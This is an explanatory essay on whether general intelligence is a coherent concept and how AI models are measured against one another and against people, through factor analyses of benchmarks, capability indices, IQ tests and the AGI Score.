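Many AI companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (Sullivan, 2025) describes as AI that is as smart as humans at a wide array of tasks. In December 2025, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Meta, said on a podcast that there was "no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

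LeCun had made the same argument in an earlier talk in Paris, where he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" (Language Log, *AMI not AGI?*). He later co-wrote a paper that proposes "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" as a better goal (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*).

There is good evidence that human intelligence is specialised. Chollet describes experiments in which people had to find the shortest route through a set of points. With few points, they quickly found nearly the best route. When asked for the longest route instead, they did worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Evolution has prepared people to find short routes but not long ones. People are also good at packing flat shapes together, worse in three dimensions and practically unable to do it in four.

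He compares intelligence with physical fitness. If many people took tests of sprinting, swimming and throwing, the results would probably all correlate, and a statistician could extract a general factor of fitness. But even the fittest person could not survive in some environments, such as the surface of Venus. Similarly, the existence of g does not show that people could do every task.

In a letter on his website, the psychologist Steven Pinker accepts g as a statistical measure but calls the wider concept of general intelligence meaningless. He defines intelligence as the use of information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and a rule change can make a good strategy bad. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. But one system could still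 be good at pursuing many goals in many environments.

### The no-free-lunch argument

The no-free-lunch theorem seems to rule out general intelligence. It states that all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Chollet relied on the theorem in his 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*.

Coin flips show why the theorem is true. Suppose a program sees the first two of three flips and has to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences, and for each pair of first flips, one sequence ends in heads and another in tails. Any program is therefore right in four of the eight sequences, whether it always predicts that the last result will repeat, always predicts the opposite, or follows some other rule.

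The theorem depends on giving every possible problem the same weight. In that case, a thousand heads in a row would be no reason to expect another head, because the sequence that continues with tails is equally likely. But the real world has regularities, and anyone who saw a thousand heads would rightly suspect a trick coin. Universal intelligence gives simple environments more weight, so Legg and Hutter reject the theorem as an objection to it. By 2019 Chollet himself noted that the theorem assumes a distribution of problems unlike our universe's, though he still held that human intelligence is specialised.

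Yudkowsky set out the reply in detail in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an organisation he co-founded. He describes four predictors of coin flips, each of which can handle more kinds of sequence than the one before:

1. A fixed guess always gives heads a probability of 73%.
2. Laplace's rule estimates the probability of heads from the flips so far.
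3. A human being can also notice patterns in the order of the flips.
4. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no real computer can carry out, considers every program that could have produced the flips and gives shorter programs more weight.

According to Laplace's rule, after *M* heads and *N* tails the probability that the next flip is heads is:

(*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2)

Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 before the first flip and 5/6 after four heads and no tails. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, a fixed guess of 73% has a small advantage at first, but Laplace's rule gets close to 73% after a couple of hundred flips. Laplace's rule can also approach 7% for a coin that lands heads only 7% of the time, while the fixed guess stays at 73%.

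Now suppose that the sequence is heads, tails, tails (HTT), repeated 100 times. The next three flips will again be H, T and T. The table shows the probability that each predictor gives to the correct result:

| Predictor | H | T | T | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed guess | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Laplace's rule | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Human being | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |
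| Solomonoff induction | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

Laplace's rule can estimate that a third of the flips are heads but cannot learn their order, which a person sees at once. For Solomonoff induction to predict better than a person, the sequence needs a pattern that is simple to compute but hard to see. If the flips followed the binary digits of the square root of 2, with heads for 1 and tails for 0, most people would think they were random. Solomonoff induction would eventually predict them almost perfectly, because a short program can produce them.

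A more general predictor does only slightly worse when there is no pattern to find. Suppose 100 flips of a fair coin produce 50 heads and 50 tails. Laplace's rule assigns that exact sequence about one-eighth of the probability that a constant guess of 50% does. If a biased coin produces 90 heads and 10 tails, Laplace's rule assigns the sequence about 700 trillion times as much probability as the constant guess does.

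Yudkowsky's reply defeats the no-free-lunch argument, because people care about how well a system does in a world with regularities. The reply does not contradict the evidence that humans are specialised. A person's intelligence can be narrow compared with all possible problems and still be much more general than an octopus's. LeCun is right if "general" means able to solve every problem, but AGI in Sullivan's sense requires only the ability to do a wide array of tasks.

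The four predictors are easy to order because each can learn nearly everything the one before it can. Yudkowsky claims only an informal order between widely separated levels of generality. Two systems with quite different strengths may not be possible to order in this way.

### Strange intelligence

Current AI models have strengths and weaknesses that rarely occur together in a person. The forum post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* gives an example from 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could write computer code and use dozens of languages, but when asked for a text of exactly 269 words, it produced 401. The writer could not imagine how a person might grow up with this mix of abilities.

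Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish "strange intelligence" from "familiar intelligence", which resembles our own in its behavior or its internal workings. They treat familiarity as a matter of degree. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and an AI's is stranger than either, since AI has a different structure and did not evolve to find food or mates.

One of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples is image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that recognised the original mistakes the altered version for something else. Experiments have shown that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see, though critics had earlier taken such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors with optical illusions, which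 nobody takes as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

They conclude that one ridiculous mistake does not show that an AI is unintelligent, and that a high IQ score does not show that it has the other abilities of a person with that score. In humans, solving the puzzles in an IQ test may go together with a wider set of abilities, but this is not guaranteed in a system with a different structure and history.

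Their main argument against a single scale is that the score depends on how tasks are weighted. To give a system one score, someone would have to list all the kinds of task, decide how much each one matters and combine the results. One reasonable method might give a system a score of 3.56, while another equally reasonable method might give it a very different score. Leike and Hutter's result about reference machines is a mathematical version of the same problem.

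Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that intelligence is not a single number. But in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that this provides little reassurance about superintelligence. Animal intelligence is not a single number either, and people still far outclass chimpanzees. An AI could similarly have limits and weaknesses and still far outclass people. The comparison shows that a large gap is possible without a single scale, but it doesn't establish whether AI will open up such a gap.

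### Ranking by dominance and ranking by weights

Both sides can be right, because some rankings depend on weights and others do not. Suppose that three systems take tests in three subjects, each marked out of 100:

| System | Mathematics | Planning | Recognising objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 85 |
| B | 80 | 40 | 50 |
| C | 30 | 70 | 60 |

A has the highest score in every subject, so it *dominates* the other two. B is better than C at mathematics but worse at planning and recognising objects. The overall scores depend on how much each subject counts:

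| Weights (mathematics, planning, objects) | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 85.0 | 56.7 | 53.3 | A, B, C |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 87.0 | 66.0 | 44.0 | A, B, C |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 84.0 | 52.0 | 58.0 | A, C, B |

If the weights are *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, A's lead over B is 10*w*₁ + 40*w*₂ + 35*w*₃. This is always positive, because no weight can be negative and at least one must be above zero. A's lead over C is also always positive. But B's lead over C is 50*w*₁ − 30*w*₂ − 10*w*₃, which can be positive or negative. Someone who cares mostly about mathematics will rank B higher, someone who cares mostly about planning will rank C higher, and neither is mistaken.

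Dominance also holds if the tests are marked differently. If an examiner replaced the marks with ranks, A would still come first in every subject. The size of A's lead, however, depends on the weights. A leads B by 28 points with equal weights, but the lead could be anything from 10 to 40 points with others. One can therefore call A more intelligent than B on these tasks without choosing any weights, but not say how much more intelligent it is.

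Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This is close to dominance. A machine could meet this definition even if intelligence were not a single quantity, but a claim that its intelligence doubles every year would still require a scale.

Complete dominance is rare and depends on the list of tasks. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another over all the environments a computer could simulate. For any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second when their actions differ. Humans do not dominate even chimpanzees, since a chimpanzee would probably be better at choosing a path through the trees, as a reply to *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* points out.

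Winning on nearly every task can be almost as convincing as winning on all of them. Suppose one system beats another by 20 points on nine tasks and loses by 30 points on a tenth. With equal weights, it is 15 points ahead on average. The other system leads only if the tenth task counts for more than 40% of the total. Several people who replied to the forum post expected AI to become better than people at nearly everything. One thought it would go from worse at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years, after which a single line would describe the comparison reasonably well.

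Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI has a different structure from the human brain. Individual weaknesses have not always lasted long. One user who replied to the forum post gave the 269-word task to another model, OpenAI's o3, and reported that it succeeded. But fixing one weakness does not rule out others.

For AI self-improvement, the relevant tasks are those involved in building better AI. A system that beat human researchers at all of them would be better at AI research however the tasks were weighted, even if it could not recognise a chair. If a system wrote better code but chose worse experiments, its value would depend on how much progress relied on each skill, as with B and C.

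## Whether AI models have a general factor

How tasks are weighted matters less if the systems that do better on one task also do better on the others. Human test scores follow this pattern, which is why psychologists can summarise them with a general factor, g. Several researchers have looked for the same pattern in AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. All of them found it, and benchmarks usually correlate more strongly than human tests do.

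In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to find a general factor, using a small set of models. Ilić and Gignac followed with a much larger set. More recently, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed newer benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, and Krakauer asked whether the general factor had changed over time.

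| Analysis | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three correlated factors, with 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor with 66%, and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | A first principal component with 90% |

In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in test scores. Krakauer's 90% includes some variation specific to individual tests, and counting only the variation the tests share would lower it to about 88%.

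### Three factors or one

Burnell and colleagues' three factors were comprehension (such as answering questions about a passage), language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning (such as mathematics problems). They concluded that the capabilities of language models are not "monolithic". But the factors were correlated, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 for comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 for language modelling and reasoning. Broad abilities in people also correlate, and psychologists place a general factor, g, above them, so finding three factors in language models does not rule out a general one.

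The factor model also fit the data poorly. It scored 0.70 on a standard index of fit, where researchers usually want at least 0.90. The 29 AI models were not very independent either, since 17 came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere.

One result does count against summing up a model in a single number. Models that had received instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions and answering questions, tended to do better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). Perhaps learning to answer people makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

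Ilić and Gignac took their models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. It listed results for 3,862 models in March 2024, but only 591 remained after they removed near-duplicates. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. They expected the tests to form four groups, as they might in people: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. A statistical model with those four groups did not work, but one with a general factor behind all 12 tests and a smaller factor behind the tests of knowledge and reading fitted the data.

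The correlations were so high partly because the tests were alike. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and none measured spatial ability or short-term memory. In people, verbal tests alone correlate at 0.55 to 0.60. The tests were also long, typically 300 questions, and models do not get tired. Long tests have less of the measurement error that weakens correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than in people.

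A strong general factor does not settle whether models are intelligent, because correlated scores could also come from training, just as good teaching can raise all of a pupil's marks together. Ilić and Gignac call the factor they found "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has picked up in training. Krakauer says they decided in favour of achievement, which goes further than their paper does. The argument for achievement is that an intelligence test needs unfamiliar problems, and a model's vast training text may have included problems like those on the test.

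The analysis by Haznitrama and colleagues makes it less likely that the general factor appears only because the tests are similar. Their ten benchmarks included graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming, following instructions and using software tools to carry out tasks. Each benchmark had a correlation of between 0.77 and 0.94 with the single factor, and the researchers take this as a sign that many benchmarks measure much the same thing.

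Even so, the factor may not extend to every kind of test. The same researchers gave ten models Raven's matrices as images, and the scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. In people, matrices are among the tests most closely related to g. With only ten models, the true correlation could be from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is only weak evidence that the general factor is narrower in AI than in people.

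### Why models differ from a sample of people

A general factor depends on who takes the tests. IQ norms come from a large sample of people of the same age, but it isn't clear that AI models form a population that anyone could sample. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and that the set of models in use changes much faster than any human population.

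Krakauer adds that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones. Early models therefore score low on all the tests and later ones score high, which makes the tests correlate. Developers also train their models on much of the same internet text and work to raise scores on the same well-known benchmarks. A company that prepares its new model for ten popular benchmarks will raise all ten scores, whether or not the skills have anything in common.

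If every pupil in a school, from age 5 to age 18, took the same tests, the older pupils would know more words, calculate faster and jump farther. Without an adjustment for age, scores in vocabulary, arithmetic and the long jump would therefore all correlate, and a factor analysis would find a strong general factor that mostly reflected age. Spearman removed this effect by adjusting his pupils' ranks for age.

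### How training compute can produce the pattern

In AI, training compute could have the same effect as age. Suppose that twelve models take two tests, A and B. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to both scores. Each model also does 5 points better or worse than its compute would predict on each test, and whether it does better on A is unrelated to whether it does better on B. Each cell of the table gives a model's score on A and then on B:

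| Compute | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 35, 35 | 35, 45 | 45, 35 | 45, 45 |
| 10 units | 45, 45 | 45, 55 | 55, 45 | 55, 55 |
| 100 units | 55, 55 | 55, 65 | 65, 55 | 65, 65 |

Within each row, a model's score on A gives no information about its score on B, so the correlation is zero. Across all twelve models, compute contributes 66.7 units of variance to each test and the individual differences contribute 25. The correlation is the shared part divided by the total:

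66.7/(66.7 + 25) = 0.73

This happens to equal the average correlation that Ilić and Gignac found. With twelve such tests instead of two, the first component would account for 75% of the variance.

The general factor in this example has a single real cause, the amount of compute developers used to build each model, and that amount predicts a model's scores fairly well. But compute might improve vocabulary and arithmetic through entirely separate parts of the network, in which case no model would have a general ability underlying both.

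### Controlling for size and date

If compute or a similar cause produces the whole pattern, the correlations should disappear among models that are alike in that respect. Kearns tested this with model size, which is usually measured by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model's network. Across 19 varied tasks, such as logical deduction and understanding dates, the average correlation between tasks was 0.64. After he removed the part of each score that was predictable from size, the average correlation fell to 0.48, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 62% to 49%.

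Krakauer did something similar with release dates. The date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on each of his five benchmarks. After he removed this trend, every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively, and the first component accounted for 77% of the variance, down from 90%.

The general factor is therefore not just the result of newer or larger models doing better. It could still come from compute, because size and date are imperfect measures of compute. Two models with the same number of parameters may have trained on very different amounts of data. In the example with twelve models, suppose that researchers know only the number of parameters, and that this accounts for half of the variance due to compute. Removing that half leaves 33.3 units, and the correlation falls from 0.73 to 33.3/(33.3 + 25), or 0.57. Most of the correlation remains after the adjustment,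 even though compute is the only reason the tests correlate in this example.

Kearns argues that earlier studies mistook model size for a general capability. In his own data, a standard factor analysis produced a dominant factor with 72% of the tasks' shared variance, and scores on this factor rose with size. He then fitted a new statistical model that took size into account. It had two large factors, with 41% and 36%, instead of one dominant factor. A third, with 14%, covered similar tasks to a smaller factor from the standard analysis.

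However, the new model also changed the scale of the scores, on the assumption that progress is harder near the top and bottom of a test than in the middle. If we ignore lucky guesses, a rise from 89% to 99% counts about six times as much on this scale as a rise from 50% to 60%. When Kearns changed the scale without adjusting for size, he got nearly the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The change of scale therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and the adjustment for size made little difference. A general factor in AI can look stronger or weaker depending on how researchers convert percentages into amounts of ability.

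### Whether the factor has weakened

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Krakauer argues that the general factor was already weakening by then. In his account, it was strongest from March 2023 to March 2024, when companies were all building larger versions of similar models, and declined as they began to specialise. He divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, using four benchmarks: MMLU, school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and programming (HumanEval).

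| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

The fall to 64% is based on four models, which is too few to show anything. Four models can differ in only three independent ways, so three components always account for all the variance. If the models' scores on four tests were random, the first component would still account for about 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer acknowledges that he cannot test the result statistically.

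He also reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for the last period, which he treats as a possible sign of a new dimension. This figure cannot be right, because four tests contribute 4 units of variance in total, and a first component with 64% accounts for 2.56 of them, leaving 1.44 for all the others. The error probably comes from dividing by the number of models at one step and by one fewer at another. Correcting for this gives about 1.41.

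Some of the weakening could also come from benchmarks that have become too easy. When nearly every new model scores above 90% on a test, the small differences between them are partly luck, and luck does not correlate between tests. The general factor would then appear to weaken even if the models' abilities were as closely related as before.

A comparison that adds a fifth benchmark, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, provides better evidence. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and for 77% among seven models from the following six months. Both figures are well above what chance would produce. But Krakauer does not test whether the drop from 92% to 77% could be due to chance, and a few unusual models could account for it. When he analysed all the models together on the original four benchmarks, the first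 component accounted for more than 90% of the variance throughout.

The single factor that Haznitrama and colleagues found in 2026 also suggests that the general factor has persisted since reasoning models arrived. It may well have weakened, but nobody has shown this in a large enough sample of models.

Krakauer's paper also miscounts correlations in two places. A set of *k* tests has *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so five tests have 10 pairs, six have 15 and eight have 28. The paper correctly reports 28 positive correlations for its eight benchmarks, but one passage gives 28 for six benchmarks and another gives 15 for five. These errors do not affect the finding that all the correlations were positive, though the correlation between HumanEval and a harder version of MMLU was only 0.04.

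### Signs of a second dimension

A general factor can coexist with narrower ones, as it does in people. We would have evidence of a separate mathematical ability in AI, for example, only if mathematics benchmarks correlated more strongly with each other than with tests of history. Kearns points out that if all benchmarks correlated equally, we would have no reason to think the mathematics ones measured anything specific to mathematics.

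Krakauer finds some grouping of this kind. On his five benchmarks, the second component accounts for 7% of the variance. It separates models that do relatively well on school arithmetic and programming from those that do relatively well on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. He describes this as a contrast between carrying out procedures and reasoning about hard problems.

He then removed the general factor from the scores and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative. He concluded that models gain in one area at the expense of another, but removing a general factor produces negative correlations by arithmetic alone. A pupil with marks of 70, 60 and 50 has an average of 60, and the differences from it, +10, 0 and −10, must add up to zero, so a pupil who is above their own average in one subject has to be below it in another.

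When five tests contribute equally to the general factor and have equal variance left over, the correlations that remain after removing the factor average exactly −0.25, whatever the models are like. Krakauer's average was −0.24, so it is not evidence of a trade-off. The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53.

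Researchers often decide how many factors to keep by shuffling the scores at random many times and keeping only the factors larger than those in the shuffled data. On this test, the data from Krakauer, from Haznitrama and colleagues, and from Ilić and Gignac each supported only one factor, although a single factor did not fit Ilić and Gignac's scores well. Kearns's data on 19 tasks supported five factors.

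These results do not necessarily conflict. A narrower ability can appear as a factor only if several tests measure it, which is unlikely with five or ten benchmarks from different fields. Small samples also make a real second factor hard to detect, because even shuffled data then contain large factors by chance. Kearns describes a 2024 analysis by Ruan and colleagues of 77 models and seven benchmarks, in which the first component accounted for about 80% of the variance and the first three for 97%. A single number therefore captures most of the differences between models on such benchmarks, though the rest can still matter to someone choosing between two models with similar overall scores.

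### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Factor analysis is easiest when every model has a score on every test, which is rarely the case in AI. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the possible scores were missing. Early models have no scores on the newer benchmarks, and developers have stopped reporting results on many of the older ones. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his main benchmarks.

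The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives each model a single score despite these gaps. It uses a form of item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who have answered different questions. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *D*, and a number *α* for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability:

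expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the expected score approaches 100% as capability increases. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that bring the expected scores as close as possible to all the actual scores.

We can compare models that have taken different benchmarks through the benchmarks they share with other models. Suppose two benchmarks have an *α* of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 1 and the hard one a difficulty of 4. An old model scores 73% on the easy benchmark, which corresponds to a capability of 2. A new model has taken only the hard benchmark and scores 27%, which corresponds to a capability of 3. The new model is more capable despite its lower percentage, and we would expect it to score 88% on the easy benchmark. We have to estimate the two difficulties from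 the scores of other models that took both benchmarks.

Such an index has an arbitrary zero, like the Celsius scale, because the formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. A model with an index of 150 is therefore not 50% more capable than one with an index of 100. Differences between index values mean more than differences in IQ because they correspond to predictions about benchmark scores, but this depends on the formula being right. A different curve could fit the same scores and give different gaps between models.

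Using the index also means assuming that one dimension is enough to describe a model's abilities. A model that is unusually good at programming and unusually bad at understanding images gets a single score somewhere in between. Any second dimension appears only in the errors, when the same models repeatedly do better than expected on one kind of benchmark and worse on another. Being able to calculate such an index is not evidence for a general factor, though a general factor would justify using the index as a summary.

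### What a general factor in machines implies

The rival explanations of g also apply to AI. If training compute makes a model better at everything, the general factor has a common cause. If models differ in how much useful text they trained on, and each benchmark draws on a different part of that text, the explanation is closer to Thomson's sampling model, in which tests correlate because they draw on overlapping elements. Krakauer notes that shared training data could produce the correlations without any shared mechanism inside the models.

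Researchers could separate these explanations more easily in AI than in people, because they can run experiments on models. For example, they could train many models with the same amount of compute on different mixtures of text and see whether extra mathematics also improves reading. The factor analyses use whichever models companies have released, so they cannot show what would happen if a developer changed only one thing.

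The general factor gives some support to premise 1, that intelligence is one quantity, as a description of how current models differ on current benchmarks. It gives much less support to premise 2, that machines have the same quantity as people, because a factor calculated from differences between models contains no information about people. Similarly, a fitness factor found in athletes would not apply to cars, even if faster cars were also better at climbing hills.

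For AI self-improvement, it also matters whether the correlations would hold if developers changed how they built models. In the past, a model that did better on most benchmarks usually did better on a new one too. If that was because developers gave each model more compute, it may not continue when a company trains a model specifically to write code or do mathematics. Such a model could do much better on coding or mathematics benchmarks without improving as much at the rest of AI research.

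## Measuring AI on human scales

To compare AI models with people rather than with each other, researchers have to give the models tests designed for people or measure them in a unit taken from human performance, such as hours of work.

### IQ scores for AI models

The website TrackingAI gives AI models both Mensa Norway's public online IQ test and an "offline" test whose questions it keeps unpublished. *AIs ranked by IQ*, a post on an early round of testing in March 2024, explains the method. The tester described every picture puzzle in words, as one might for a blind person, and gave each model the 35 questions twice. A model that averaged 13 correct answers got an IQ of 85, the lowest score Mensa Norway reports. For weaker models, the tester extended the scale downwards by 3 points per question. If each question has six possible answers, random guessing gets about 6 right, for an IQ of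 about 64 on the extended scale.

Scores have risen quickly since then:

| Date | Model | Public test | Offline test |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 136 | 116 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro | 150 | – |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | – | 136 |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | – | 130 |

The o3 scores come from CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, the score of 150 from its *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test*, and the July scores from the ETtoday report. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) gives 145 as the highest public score in April 2026, shared by xAI's Grok-4.20 and a version of GPT-5.4 Pro that reads the pictures itself. If a question near the top of the scale is also worth about 3 points, the difference between 150 and 145 is less than two questions.

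A separate site, AI IQ, estimates the IQs of more than 50 models and plots them on a bell curve. According to VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here*, some technologists welcomed the charts because they make a confusing market easier to follow, while critics called the approach misleading.

### Why the same score means something different

An IQ of 150 is supposed to mean that a person outscores 99.96% of people. A model with that score has answered as many questions correctly as such a person would. But nobody has shown that the score predicts the same other abilities in machines as in people, or that the test measures the same thing in the same way in both (measurement invariance).

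The test questions may also have been in a model's training data. o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the offline one. Among people, an IQ of 136 is in the top 1 in 120, and 116 is in the top 1 in 7. Leaked questions could explain the gap, but so could a harder offline test.

A model's score also depends on the format of the questions. In June 2025, o3 scored 133 on TrackingAI's test when it received the questions in words and 86 when it received them as pictures. Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus scored 118 and 80. The best models have since become much better at reading the pictures, as the score of 145 suggests. But o3's scores on two versions of the same test were 47 points apart, and it isn't obvious which one to compare with a person's.

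Tests for people also rely on everyone finding roughly the same questions hard. Haznitrama and colleagues found signs that the order of difficulty is different for machines. When they rewrote Raven's matrices as strings of symbols, nine people solved only 43 to 44% of them. In an earlier study, a different group of people solved 81% of picture matrices. Models did better with the symbols than with the pictures.

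The researchers also used a memory test in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and tries not to search the same box twice needlessly. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the record, yet several scored close to zero on the hardest picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text containing no new information. People had trouble remembering their moves, but the models struggled to use even a visible record. This contrast is large, although the human samples are tiny.

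Suppose that a person and a model take a test with ten questions of each of four kinds:

| Kind of question | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Number series | 6 | 10 |
| Rules stated in words | 5 | 10 |
| Patterns in pictures | 9 | 5 |
| Rotated shapes | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 28 | 28 |

The person and the model get the same IQ because their total scores are the same. But the person solves 85% of the visual questions and 55% of the others, while the model solves 40% of the visual questions and all of the others. An employer who hired on the total would badly misjudge one of them, whichever kind of work the job involved. The tie also depends on the mix of questions. Without the rotated shapes, the model would win 25 to 20.

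### Ten human abilities

A profile of separate abilities avoids some of these problems. Krakauer observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without using the psychology of human intelligence, which already defines it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and bases its test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, the three-level model of human abilities that most psychologists use.

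The "AGI Score" covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10% and divided into narrower ones. The 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning, for example, are split into 4 for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for understanding what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for working out an unstated rule from feedback. A grader gives the model tasks of each kind, adapted from tests for people, and judges whether it can do them.

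| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

This score is the share of tasks on a list that a model can do, so unlike an IQ, it does not depend on how people rank. A score of 100% represents someone highly proficient in every area, which is a higher standard than having a college degree. Having no fixed set of questions makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but it also means two graders can give the same model different scores.

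GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so only the size of its lead depends on how the abilities are weighted. A third of the 30-point gain came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it could not handle images or sound. Someone interested only in text would see a smaller improvement.

The effect of GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories also depends on the weights. GPT-5 would score 63% if that ability did not count and 52% if it counted double. Hendrycks and colleagues say that equal weights are just one of several reasonable choices and recommend reporting the whole profile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the psychological theory is older than the debate about AI and independent of it, unlike the adapted tasks, the weights and the pass mark. It says researchers should disclose those choices.

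Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging itself, because an average lets a strength make up for any weakness. He replaces it with a family of averages, in which a number *p* controls how much a weakness costs:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ)/*n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores on the *n* abilities. Suppose a system scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, 50. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches 30, and at −1 it is 18. Fourati takes the mean of the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-5's score then falls from 58% (its total in an earlier version of the scores) to 24%, and GPT-4's falls from 27% to 7%.

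This goes too far in the other direction. If any score is zero, the result is zero for every *p* at or below 0, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Even then, a system with perfect scores on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would get only about 38%. He points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's 10 to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles. But that score depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles, so the match is weak evidence.

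Whether a strength can make up for a weakness depends on the task. A model that can't store new memories can still answer a medical question, but it will struggle to learn a company's habits over several months. Developers partly work around this by giving the model thousands of pages of text at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect them to fail on work that requires days or weeks of accumulated context.

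### Tests calibrated on people

ARC Prize, which runs the tests based on Chollet's ARC puzzles, tries its tasks on people as well as machines. It released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. In *Which AI reasoning model is best?*, ARC Prize reported "common and complete failure" on this test by reasoning systems from every major company, and concluded that AGI still needed new ideas.

ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve every game, but the best AI model scored about 0.5% when the benchmark was released.

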